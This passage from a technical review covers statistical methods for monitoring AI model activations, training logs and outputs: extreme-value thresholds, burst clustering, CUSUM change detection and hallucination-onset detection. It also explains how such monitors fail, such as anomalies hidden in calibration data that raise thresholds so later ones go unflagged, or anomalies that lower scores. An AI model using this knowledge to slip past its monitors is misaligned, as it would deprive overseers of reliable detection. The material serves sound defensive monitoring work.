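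where ν is the degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution, 5 by default. This divides every text's score by the same 1.29, so the ranking of texts, and hence the AUROC, cannot change. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the new normalisation raised AUROC from 0.813 to 0.818. Their appendix gives a different formula, with V outside the square root. Dividing by V instead of √V would change the ranking and might explain the gain, but it would have nothing to do with heavy tails. In their own test, changing ν from 3 to 7 left the AUROC the same to within 0.0001.

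Their evidence for heavy tails is also modest. Scores on adversarially altered texts had an excess kurtosis of 0.39, which matches a t distribution with about 19 degrees of freedom, not 5. A t distribution could still be useful for setting the threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations if scores are Gaussian and 7.5 if they follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

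### Promised and achieved false-alarm rates

Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, checked whether extrapolated thresholds produce their target false-alarm rates. He modelled the normal data in seven public datasets as mixtures of Gaussians and scored each observation by its negative log-likelihood. He then set generalised Pareto thresholds on the training scores and counted false alarms on new normal data, averaging over five random splits.

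| Dataset | Dimensions | False alarms, target 1% | False alarms, target 0.1% | Anomalies caught, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

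The thresholds worked well in up to 16 dimensions, but in 64 dimensions the false-alarm rate was 12 times the stricter target. Asadi attributes this to the mixture model, which fits poorly in high dimensions. Setting the threshold on the training data probably raised the rate further, because a flexible model gives its own training examples unusually good scores. That problem should be more severe for a layer with 4,096 units, but a separate calibration set would avoid it. Asadi did not test false-alarm rates too low to estimate directly from the data, which are the main reason to extrapolate.

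*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) did extrapolate that far, for a test that detects hardware errors in matrix multiplication. The test computes the sum of each row of the product two ways. On healthy hardware the results differ only by rounding, so a large difference suggests an error. Khosla wanted one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so the false-alarm rate per row had to be about 1 in 4 billion, and he had about 80 million differences from healthy hardware to extrapolate from.

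Before examining the tail, Khosla committed to fitting it above three values of t and to calling the result untrustworthy if the alarm levels differed by more than a factor of two. One of the three could not be evaluated. He also tested whether the rows were independent. The number of rows above the 99% quantile varied between multiplications almost exactly as it would if the rows were independent, with a variance ratio of 0.985, but this doesn't establish independence further out in the tail.

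The alarm level came out at 3.14 millionths, and its true false-alarm rate is probably well above the claimed one in a million. In two earlier runs on healthy hardware, the largest differences were 2.68 millionths in 500 multiplications and 3.25 millionths in 2,000. Khosla finds it reassuring that the alarm level lies between these two values, but the larger one exceeds it, so at least one of the 2,000 healthy multiplications would have raised a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were one in a million, the chance of that would be only 0.2%.

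A heavy tail can come from a score's formula, as it did in an earlier version of Khosla's score. He had divided each difference by a sum of positive and negative numbers, which sometimes nearly cancelled. The largest score was then 389 times the median, and the scores correlated strongly (0.79) with the reciprocal of the denominator. Dividing by a sum of absolute values removed the problem. When a score that is a ratio has a large ξ, it is worth checking the denominator before concluding that the network is heavy-tailed.

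### Drift and contaminated calibration data

Extrapolated thresholds become less accurate when the data change over time. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-Tailed Time Series* (Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet, 2021) compares predicted with observed upper-tail probabilities for a series of Twitter mention counts. The average error was 0.96 percentage points for SPOT and 1.08 for DSPOT. These errors are about ten times a target of 0.1%, although they may be smaller at the most extreme quantiles. DSPOT adjusts only for changes in the mean, not in the spread or the tail. The paper also tests a neural network that predicts the whole distribution at each step, including the ξ and σ of both tails, which reduced the error to 0.42 points.

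The effect of a change in spread on the false-alarm rate depends on ξ. Suppose the excesses become 20% larger while the share of scores above t stays the same. At a one-in-a-million threshold, the false-alarm rate rises about fivefold if ξ is 0 but less than twofold if ξ is 0.3, because the alarm level is already much higher in that case.

Regular refitting is a remedy, but a cautious schedule can make the threshold adapt very slowly. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez et al., 2026) refits the tail every month and uses the ordinary empirical quantile when there are fewer than 30 excesses. To prevent abrupt changes, it sets each new threshold to 95% of the old one plus 5% of the newly fitted one. After a lasting change in the data, the threshold needs about 14 months to move halfway to its new level. The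 target exceedance probability was 1%, but the detector flagged 2.3% of normal samples on one mission and 19.9% on another. Merging alarms less than six hours apart may explain part of the excess.

Calibration data may also contain anomalies. Suppose the 2,000 excesses in the earlier example are exponential, so that ξ is 0 and the one-in-a-million alarm level is 9.9 above t. Adding just 20 anomalies, each 30 above t, raises the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ to about 0.28 and the alarm level to about 47 above t. Neither these anomalies, which make up 0.02% of the data, nor later ones of the same size would then raise an alarm. SPOT is vulnerable to this because nobody checks its initial batch for anomalies.

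Before training, Alcarria and colleagues discard outliers based on how many MADs they lie from the median. This keeps outliers from distorting the fit, but it may also remove part of the normal tail and make the threshold too low. *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory* (Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues, 2019) avoids a fixed cutoff by treating whether each observation is anomalous as unknown. Its algorithm alternates between estimating which observations are anomalous and refitting the normal data as a set of clusters. It fits the tail to the observations' probability densities, so a point in the gap between two clusters can count as extreme even if each of its coordinates is ordinary. The user must still supply a rough prior estimate of the share of anomalies.

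### Anomalies that are not extreme in the score

Even a perfectly calibrated threshold misses anomalies that don't raise the score. Khosla flipped single bits in the results of multiplications to imitate hardware errors. The test caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude, but none of 600 cases with flips in the least significant bits. Those flips changed the results too little to stand out from normal rounding.

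Other anomalies can lower the score instead of raising it. Berglind and colleagues found that the maximum activations of anomalous images could lie on either side of the normal range. Asadi built windows entirely from normal observations but changed the proportions of the different types. On three low-dimensional datasets, the average negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.00 for these windows, because nearly all of them scored lower than the normal windows did. An alarm on high scores would miss them, but one on low scores could catch them, and Siffer and colleagues' algorithms can monitor both tails at once. Monitoring both requires estimating a second ξ and leaves each tail only half of the permitted false alarms.

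## Counting extremes that arrive in bursts

At a false-alarm rate of one token in 10,000, the false alarms could come one at a time or in bursts of ten separated by long quiet stretches. The average rate is the same either way, but bursts interrupt fewer answers and make the rate harder to estimate.

### Why extremes cluster

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a unit that responds to a passage's topic can stay active throughout it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this in five language models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe each token's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. The runs generally grew longer with depth, then levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the network. Frequently active features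 have longer runs by chance, so they also shuffled the positions within each text, which kept each feature's frequency but destroyed the order. Most of the growth with depth then disappeared.

The length of these runs differs between features as well as layers. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a feature activates, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a time that varies widely between features. The alignment faded faster in texts stitched together from unrelated documents. Neither result is specifically about extreme values, so a user still has to measure how the extremes of a given unit cluster.

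Successive training steps share weights, so if one update damages them, the loss stays high on the next batches until training repairs the damage. *SPAM* (2025) also found that gradient spikes coincide with bumps in the loss, so alarms on the two signals may come from a single event.

A detector can create bursts of its own. If its score is the largest of the last three values, one extreme value keeps the score high for three tokens, even when the values are independent.

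### The extremal index

Let p be the probability that one observation exceeds a high threshold. A block of n independent observations contains no exceedance with probability (1 − p)^n. For many dependent streams, the probability is instead about

P(no exceedance in n observations) ≈ (1 − p)^(nθ)

The extremal index θ lies between 0 and 1. When θ = 0.2, a block of 1,000 tokens is as likely to contain no exceedances as 200 independent tokens.

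The extremal index θ is also the reciprocal of the mean burst size. When exceedances are rare, a block contains at least one with probability about nθp, and the mean number per block is np. Blocks with at least one exceedance therefore contain np/(nθp) = 1/θ on average.

In the earlier threshold example, 2,000 of 100,000 reference scores exceeded t. If these exceedances came in 400 bursts, the mean burst size is 5 and θ is 0.2. A stretch of 200 tokens contains four exceedances on average. If exceedances were independent, about 2% of such stretches would contain none, but with θ = 0.2 the share is 45%.

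Heavy tails make bursts longer. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, discuss a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus an independent shock with tail index α. For the magnitudes of this series,

θ = 1 − |φ|^α

A large shock is multiplied by φ at each step, so it takes longer to fall below the threshold if it starts far above, as heavy-tailed shocks often do. With φ = 0.8, θ is 0.49 for α = 3 and 0.20 for α = 1.

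With Gaussian shocks θ is 1, meaning that bursts disappear as the threshold rises, though slowly. With φ = 0.8, a value more than two standard deviations above the mean is followed immediately by another 43% of the time. At four standard deviations, this falls to 16%. An estimate of θ from a moderate threshold can therefore be too low for a higher one.

### Grouping exceedances into bursts

The runs rule groups exceedances by the gaps between them:

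1. Choose a threshold and a gap l, and mark every exceedance.
2. Put two successive exceedances in the same burst if fewer than l ordinary observations separate them. Otherwise, start a new burst.
3. Divide the number of bursts by the number of exceedances to estimate θ.

The blocks estimator uses fixed boundaries instead:

1. Divide the stream into blocks of equal length r.
2. Count each block with at least one exceedance as one burst.
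3. Divide that count by the total number of exceedances.

Suppose a text has 60 tokens, and the score exceeds the threshold at tokens 10, 11, 14, 15, 16, 40, 47 and 48. It exceeds a higher threshold only at tokens 11, 15 and 47.

| Method | Lower threshold: bursts, θ | Higher threshold: bursts, θ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, gap 1 | 4, 0.50 | 3, 1.00 |
| Runs, gap 3 | 3, 0.38 | 3, 1.00 |
| Runs, gap 10 | 2, 0.25 | 2, 0.67 |
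| Blocks of 10 | 4, 0.50 | 2, 0.67 |
| Blocks of 20 | 3, 0.38 | 2, 0.67 |

The same 60 tokens give estimates from 0.25 to 1. *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index* (2011) shows the same problem in longer series and notes that any particular estimate is difficult to justify without an objective way to choose the threshold. The choice between runs and blocks estimators matters less, since *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (2021) proves that the two have the same limiting variance.

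Long blocks have a further problem, because one block can contain several bursts. If the 400 bursts in the main example start at random, about 275 of 500 blocks of 200 tokens contain an exceedance, and the blocks estimate is 0.14 instead of 0.2. Solving the definition of θ directly corrects this:

θ estimate = log(share of blocks without an exceedance) / (r log(1 − p))

Here it gives log(0.45) / (200 log 0.98) = 0.20. *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) showed that using all overlapping blocks makes this kind of estimate more precise and less biased.

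*A nonparametric estimator of the extremal index* (Cai, 2019) gives a rule for choosing the gap from the data. Widening the gap can only merge bursts, so the runs estimate falls and then levels off. The rule picks the smallest gap after which every one-step increase lowers the estimate by less than 1/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. For 2,000 exceedances, 1/√k is 0.022.

The intervals estimator needs no gap at all. It uses the N − 1 waiting times T between N successive exceedances:

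θ estimate = 2 (sum of (T − 1))² / ((N − 1) × sum of (T − 1)(T − 2))

The result is capped at 1, and is 0.51 for the eight exceedances in the short text. The method works because bursts produce many short waits and a few very long ones, so the waiting times vary more when θ is small. Buriticá and colleagues compared several estimators on 1,000 simulated series of 5,000 values, with θ at 0.8 and at about 0.28. The intervals estimator worked well in both cases with a threshold exceeded by the top 3% of values, while most of the other methods needed different settings for different θ. It is a reasonable default for estimating θ, but assigning alarms to episodes still requires a gap.

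In *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026) used a three-day gap to separate bursts in simulated rainfall and found a mean burst size of 1.686. Rainfall has a natural timescale, but a suitable gap for activations probably depends on the feature and layer.

### Episodes, error bars and waiting times

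In the main example, the 2,000 alarms form 400 episodes for an operator to investigate. Clustering also reduces the number of interrupted answers. The earlier estimate assumed independent alarms and found that false alarms on one token in 10,000 would interrupt nearly one answer in ten. With θ = 0.2, they interrupt about 2%. An operator who could accept interrupting nearly one answer in ten could therefore allow false alarms on one token in 2,000 and catch fainter anomalies.

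Estimated rates, however, become less certain. In Robert (2009), *Inference for the Limiting Cluster Size Distribution of Extreme Values*, bursts arrive independently at random, and each contains a random number of exceedances. The variance of the total count is then

variance = expected number of bursts × mean squared burst size

If the exceedances were independent, the count of 2,000 would have a standard deviation of 45. If they arrive in 400 bursts of exactly five, the standard deviation is 100. If the burst sizes instead follow a geometric distribution with mean 5, the mean squared size is 45 and the standard deviation of the count is 134. The 95% confidence interval for the exceedance rate is then 1.74% to 2.26%, three times as wide as the interval of 1.91% to 2.09% under independence.

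The raw rate also understates the wait for the next burst. Exceedances occur on 2% of tokens, or one in 50, but new bursts start only once every 250 tokens on average. About 80% of the waits between exceedances are short ones within a burst. A quiet stretch of several hundred tokens is therefore not evidence that a problem has gone away.

### Bursts without extreme values

Grouping exceedances misses a burst if none of its points exceeds the threshold. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) uses the term "collective anomaly" for an anomalous run of consecutive points, and notes that most online methods look for isolated points instead. A collective anomaly is temporary, unlike a lasting shift.

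Suppose 1,000 consecutive tokens shift by a quarter of a standard deviation. About three of them will lie more than three standard deviations above the normal mean, compared with 1.3 in normal Gaussian data, which is too small a difference to notice. A sum over a sliding window makes the shift obvious. For standardised values x in a window of h tokens, the score is

window score = (sum of x) / √h

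If normal values are independent, this score has a standard deviation of 1 for every window length. A window that covers the burst has an average score of 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9.

The start and length of a burst are unknown in advance, so the detector has to scan many windows and use a higher threshold to limit false alarms. Sharpnack and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives*, derived thresholds for independent Gaussian data. For a burst of known length h in a sequence of n tokens, the threshold is √(2 log(n/h)) plus a smaller correction. With a million tokens and a 5% chance of any false alarm, it is about 4.6 for a burst of 1,000 tokens. If the user knows only that the burst lasts at least 100 tokens, the threshold rises to about 5.5. The burst in the example would still exceed it about 99% of the time.

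A stream contains fewer separate long windows than short ones, so long windows can have a lower threshold. In very large samples, thresholds that depend on window length recover the power lost by not knowing the burst's length, unless the burst covers too much of the stream. At a million tokens, the gain is small. The threshold for a burst of 10,000 tokens falls from 5.5 to 5.2, whereas knowing the length would lower it to 4.1. For a burst of 1,000 tokens, there is no gain. Checking every window would require about half a trillion sums, but Sharpnack and Arias-Castro show that a well-chosen subset loses no power in the limit and takes time nearly proportional to the stream's length.

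Luo and colleagues learn a window for each feature instead of choosing one. Their autoencoder keeps a running state equal to λ times the previous state plus (1 − λ) times the current activation. The largest permitted λ, 0.999, gives a memory of about 1,000 tokens. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads, features with long memories kept the attack detectable over long contexts. However, the autoencoder learns λ by reconstructing ordinary text, so the memory may not match the duration of an unfamiliar anomaly.

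The theoretical thresholds are too low when nearby tokens are positively correlated. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the window score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1. A threshold of 5.5 is then only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found a component of the correlation that does not fade with distance, because each text has its own average activation. Subtracting that average removes the component, but it would also hide an anomaly that lasts for the whole text. As with kurtosis, it is safer to set the threshold using windows of normal text.

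### A single value that looks like a burst

Heavy tails cause another kind of false alarm, in which a single extreme value raises the window score without any burst. A value x adds x/√h to the score of a window of h tokens, so in a 100-token window, one value of 60 adds as much as 100 values of 0.6. If normal values follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a million tokens contain on average 1.3 values more than 55 standard deviations above the mean. Each would typically lift a 100-token window to 5.5 or more. The chance of at least one such value is about 72%, although the threshold was meant to allow a 5% chance of any false alarm.

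Capping the values before summing them prevents this. With a cap of 5, one value can add at most 0.5 to the score of a 100-token window, and the cap hardly affects the score of a burst of small shifts. The capped sum will miss a real anomaly that consists of one extreme value, so the detector also needs a separate test for single values. *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018) introduces CAPA, an algorithm that searches for single-value anomalies and bursts together, in time proportional to the length of the data.

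### What the largest value leaves out

Analysts often keep only the largest value of each burst, because the usual method of fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to excesses over a threshold assumes they are independent. In the main example, this leaves 400 values instead of 2,000 and, for ξ = 0.1, raises the standard error of ξ from a nominal 0.025 to 0.055. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, call the practice wasteful and warn that wrongly identified bursts can cause substantial bias. In the limit, the largest value of a burst has the same distribution as a randomly chosen exceedance, so analysts can instead fit all the exceedances and widen the error bars to allow for dependence.

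Keeping only the largest value also discards the burst's duration and total size. A single token 8 units above the threshold and a run of 40 tokens that peaks at 8 units above it and averages 5 would look identical, although their total excesses are 8 and 200. In training logs, duration can matter more than peak height. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that loss spikes lasting a few steps do little harm, while longer ones can push benchmark results close to chance. *K2-V2* describes letting training continue through a narrow spike but returning to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

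The extremal index does not preserve this information either, because it depends only on the mean burst size. It is 0.2 both for 400 bursts of five exceedances and for 399 isolated exceedances plus one burst of 1,601. A log that records the start, length, peak and total excess of each episode would distinguish the two cases.

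## Detecting a sudden shift as it happens

A monitor that can pause a training run or interrupt an answer has to decide after every new observation whether the stream has changed, whereas a log of episodes describes bursts only after they end. Average run length and detection delay measure how well the monitor does this. The average run length is the mean number of normal observations between false alarms, and the detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both, so reducing false alarms also slows detection.

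### The CUSUM recursion

E. S. Page proposed the standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. It keeps a running total S of the evidence for a change. If p₀ is the probability density of normal observations and p₁ the density after the change, each new observation x updates the total to

S = max(0, previous S + log(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

and CUSUM raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The logarithm is positive when x is more likely after the change than before it. The reset at zero keeps a long normal stretch from building up a negative balance that later evidence would have to overcome.

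Suppose normal values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change raises the mean to 1 at the sixth observation. The log-likelihood ratio for an observation x is then x − 0.5.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
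| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at the tenth observation, the fifth after the shift. No single value is more than 2.1 standard deviations from the normal mean, so a limit of three standard deviations would have missed the change. The alarm comes sooner than usual here because the five shifted values happen to be a little high. On average it takes about eight observations after the shift, and the average run length is about 340.

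Banerjee and Sharma (2009) computed the average run length for higher thresholds in the same Gaussian case in *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection*. It is 930 at h = 5 and 19,020 at h = 8, so each extra unit multiplies it by about 2.7. This exponential growth requires the average increment to be negative on normal data, so that S keeps returning to zero (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022).

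### Lorden's bound

In 1971 Gary Lorden found a limit on how fast any detector can be. For long average run lengths, the delay is at least about

ln(average run length) / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change, or in other words the evidence that each such observation supplies, measured in nats. Lorden's delay is a worst case over both the time of the change and the data that precede it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports Lorden's proof that CUSUM reaches the bound in the limit, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

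For a Gaussian whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. With an average run length of a million, the bound is 28 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 442 for a quarter of one. The average run length has less effect, since raising it from a thousand to a million only doubles the bound.

The formula is accurate only in the limit of very long run lengths, and at practical run lengths CUSUM can detect a shift sooner than the formula predicts. In the worked example, the formula gives 11.7 observations, but the average delay is about 8. For this shift, the difference stays at roughly three observations however high the threshold is, but it is much larger for smaller shifts. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and an average run length of a million, CUSUM takes an average of about 300 observations, while the formula gives 442.

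Lorden also found an upper bound, described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), on the average amount by which a running sum overshoots a threshold. The bound is the mean square of the positive part of an increment, divided by the mean increment. In the example, this is 1.04/0.5, or about 2.1, so the average delay is at most (4 + 2.1)/0.5, or about 12 observations.

All of this assumes independent observations. If tokens are as correlated as in the window-score example, a threshold designed for an average run length of a million would give an average in the hundreds, so here too the threshold should be calibrated on normal text.

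### What heavy tails do

CUSUM needs the densities before and after the change. When they are unknown, a common substitute adds x − c at each step, where c lies between the two means. Banerjee and Sharma compared the average run length of this raw sum for a Gaussian and a Pareto distribution (a power law) with the same mean and variance.

| Threshold | Gaussian | Pareto, tail index 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
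| 5 | 930 | 800 |
| 6 | 2,551 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 6,950 | 1,455 |
| 8 | 19,020 | 1,880 |

The Pareto column rises slowly because single values cause most of the false alarms. A Pareto value large enough to take the sum from zero past 8 occurs about once in 2,000 observations, which is close to the total false-alarm rate. An average run length of a million requires a threshold of about 12 for Gaussian data and about 170 for Pareto data. If the change makes the average increment +0.5, the detection delay is about 24 observations with the Gaussian threshold and 340 with the Pareto threshold.

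The log-likelihood ratio of a heavy-tailed model avoids this problem. If a change makes a Pareto tail heavier, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of x, which, as Banerjee and Sharma observe, turns a heavy tail into a light one. For a shift in the mean, it can even stay bounded. Take a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a shift of one scale unit:

log-likelihood ratio = 2 log((3 + x²) / (3 + (x − 1)²))

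The ratio peaks at 1.14 when x is 2.3. A value of 50 adds only 0.08, compared with 49.5 in the raw sum, because such a value is about equally likely before and after the change.

Heavy tails can speed up detection if the detector uses the right model. For a small shift of the same size in standard deviations, each observation from this t distribution provides about twice as much evidence as one from a Gaussian, so the delay is about half as long. But the right model is hard to know, because studies still disagree about the tails of gradient noise, and the distribution of activations varies from unit to unit.

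### Detectors that need no model of the tail

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, require much less. Their detector estimates the mean of each stretch of data with clipped gradient steps:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × clip(x − old estimate)

Clipping shortens any difference longer than a fixed limit, so one extreme value can move the estimate only slightly. The detector splits the data since the last alarm at every possible point and raises an alarm if the estimates on the two sides differ by more than their error bounds allow. It updates one estimate for every possible starting point, so the computation per observation grows until the next alarm.

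On average, the share of alarms that are false stays at or below a chosen level for independent data in any number of dimensions, provided the variance has a known limit and the mean lies in a known bounded range. This guarantee comes with a longer detection delay, and the theory gives no guarantee for shifts smaller than roughly log(n)/√n, where n is the number of observations before the change.

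In their simulations, the mean changed three times, 400 observations apart. They scored each detector by summing, over time, the difference between the true number of changes and the number detected. If there were no false alarms, dividing this total by three gives the average delay. For a shift of one standard deviation in one-dimensional Gaussian data, the average delay was about 91 observations for the clipped detector and 21 for one designed for light tails. On Pareto data, the clipped detector's delay rose only to about 99, while the other detector's total rose from 64 to 19,913 because of false alarms. These tests used less cautious constants than those in the theorem, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the detector they ran.

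*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the shortest possible detection delay when up to a fraction ε of the observations can take any value. The rest have a finite moment of order v, which roughly means a tail index above v. In the results below, which omit constants and logarithmic factors, κ is the size of the shift relative to the spread of the normal data, n is the number of observations before the change, and a is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

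| Size of shift κ | Delay |
|---|---|
| Below ε^(1 − 1/v) or n^(−1/2) | No detector can guarantee detection |
| From there up to 1 | ln(n/a) / κ² |
| From 1 to ε^(−1/v) | ln(n/a) / (v ln κ) |
| Above ε^(−1/v) | ln(n/a) / ln(1/ε) |

For shifts below 1, the delay depends on κ just as it does for Gaussian data, so heavy tails lengthen the delay only slightly if the shift is large enough to detect. They lengthen it much more for larger shifts. Doubling a shift from 10 to 20 cuts the delay by 75% with Gaussian tails and no contamination, but by only 23% in the third row. In the last row, a larger shift no longer shortens the delay, because a few contaminated values in succession could look like a shift of any size. With 1% contamination, the probability of three contaminated values in a row is one in a million.

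The detector that achieves these rates compares the start of the stream with its most recent stretch, using medians when the stretches are short and a robust mean when they are long. It needs ε and the heaviness of the tail as inputs. Tang and colleagues treat isolated strange values as noise to be ignored, so the detector treats an anomaly that affects less than a fraction ε of the observations as contamination. This is a drawback when searching for rare anomalies, and the detection delay does not measure it.

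### When the distribution after the change is unknown

CUSUM also depends on a roughly correct guess about the change. If it is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is 0.4, the average increment is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so S keeps returning to zero. If the real shift is 0.6 and the average run length is a million, the delay is about 85 observations, compared with 62 for a correctly tuned CUSUM. Three methods avoid the guess, but each has a drawback.

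One can run a separate CUSUM for each plausible alternative and raise an alarm when any reaches the threshold. The combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, so adding ln K to the threshold is enough to offset the effect of running K alternatives. For 100 alternatives, this adds 4.6 to the threshold, and the alarm takes about nine more observations when D is 0.5. With infinitely many alternatives, such as every direction of change in a layer, one has to find the best alternative again for each possible starting time. The amount of computation grows with the length of the stream, and so does the chance that some direction fits the noise.

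*A Binning Approach to Quickest Change Detection with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Lau, Tay and Veeravalli, 2018) describes a method that needs only the distribution of values before the shift. It divides the range of values into N bins that are equally likely under that distribution. After each reset, it estimates how often new values fall into each bin and uses these estimates in place of the post-shift distribution p₁. The average run length between false alarms is at least e^h, where h is the alarm threshold. With 16 bins and an average run length of 500, the method detected a shift of 0.75 standard deviations after 17.9 observations on average, compared with about 14 for a CUSUM given the size of the shift. It detected a doubling of the standard deviation after 21.5 observations, and a change from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance after about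 154.

More bins preserve more of the difference between the distributions but take longer to estimate. In a test where a Gaussian changed to a mixture of two overlapping Gaussians, Lau and colleagues found that performance improved up to 8 bins and worsened from there to 64. Every value in the top bin counts equally, which limits the effect of heavy tails but also makes the method nearly insensitive to extremes. With 16 bins, the top one begins at 1.5 standard deviations and holds a sixteenth of normal values, so a value of 50 counts the same as a value of 2.

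Betting-based tests learn what to look for as they go. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the monitor uses past data to choose a function f that should be larger after a change. Its return r on the next observation is the value of f there minus the average of f over a calibration set of normal data. Wealth then follows the rule

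new wealth = (1 + old wealth) × (1 + λr)

where λ is the fraction staked. On normal data the expected return is zero, so expected wealth grows by only the one unit added at each step. An alarm at a wealth of W therefore gives an average run length of at least W, however the monitor chooses f, provided that it never uses the observation it is about to bet on.

This guarantee is exact only if the average of f on normal data is known. If the average is estimated from a calibration set, the guarantee holds in the limit of a large set, though 30 examples were enough in the paper's tests. An average run length in the millions would probably need more examples, because an error in the estimated average affects every bet.

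The tests included restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a known model update. Monitors that adapted the score f generally detected the change faster than monitors that kept it fixed. On the reviews, even a fixed score based on a written description of the true change was slow, because the description did not match how the change appeared in the numerical representation. Yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model helped when the change was narrow and easy to put into words. General text representations worked better for the clinical notes, whose whole structure changed.

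Detection is delayed because the monitor needs some observations from after the shift to learn f, and then needs time to accumulate wealth. Zhou and colleagues limit λ so that one bet can at most double the money staked. Growing from zero to a wealth of a million therefore takes at least 19 observations, however abnormal the first one is.

### The onset of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to language model output. A hallucination here is a passage that human annotators marked as unfaithful to the source material. The test data were 2,700 generated texts from the RAGTruth collection, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens. Each token had 33 features, including its log-probability and a measure of whether the source supported the text.

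Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats per token. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower than this.

| Detector | Average delay when caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
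| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It caught under a third of the onsets, taking 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. If each miss counts as the maximum possible delay, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from a better score for each token. Adding up the evidence with CUSUM shortened the delay by about 4.5 tokens.

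An average run length of 100 also allows many false alarms. The texts average about 126 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, roughly 70% of clean texts would have at least one. Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, which may be why the CUSUM version caught more onsets at an average run length of 200 (32%) than at 50 (19%).

Some of the detections are probably luck. The published delays imply that about 75 tokens remain when a hallucination begins. Random alarms at a rate of one per 100 tokens would then catch about 32% of onsets with an average delay of 33 tokens, almost exactly matching the linear detector. The recurrent network reacts much sooner than random alarms would, but it does not catch more onsets.

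The observed delay of 11.5 tokens exceeds the 1.3-token floor partly because the network's score carries only 0.78 nats per token, which alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to detection happening too quickly for the long-run formulas to be accurate. A formula that allows for the correlation between successive scores predicts a much longer delay than observed, about 126 tokens. The floor is itself rough, because it relies on a figure of 3.5 nats from a simple Gaussian model. Most of that figure reflects changes in the spread of the features, and the shift in their means supplies only 0.40 nats.

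Itkin trained the detector on labelled hallucinations, so their signature was known in advance. The study also includes a test much closer to the case where the signature is unknown. It used only faithful tokens as its reference, checked for a shift in the mean of the 33 features in any direction, and caught 2% of onsets. The weak shift in the means partly explains this low rate, but the result also suggests that much of the labelled detector's performance came from the labels.

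### Changes to a model behind an API

Detection is easier when the change lasts for days. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor scores such as hallucination or refusal rates across many interactions and look for persistent departures from normal. Customers also need to detect such changes, because a provider can replace or compress the model behind an API without telling them.

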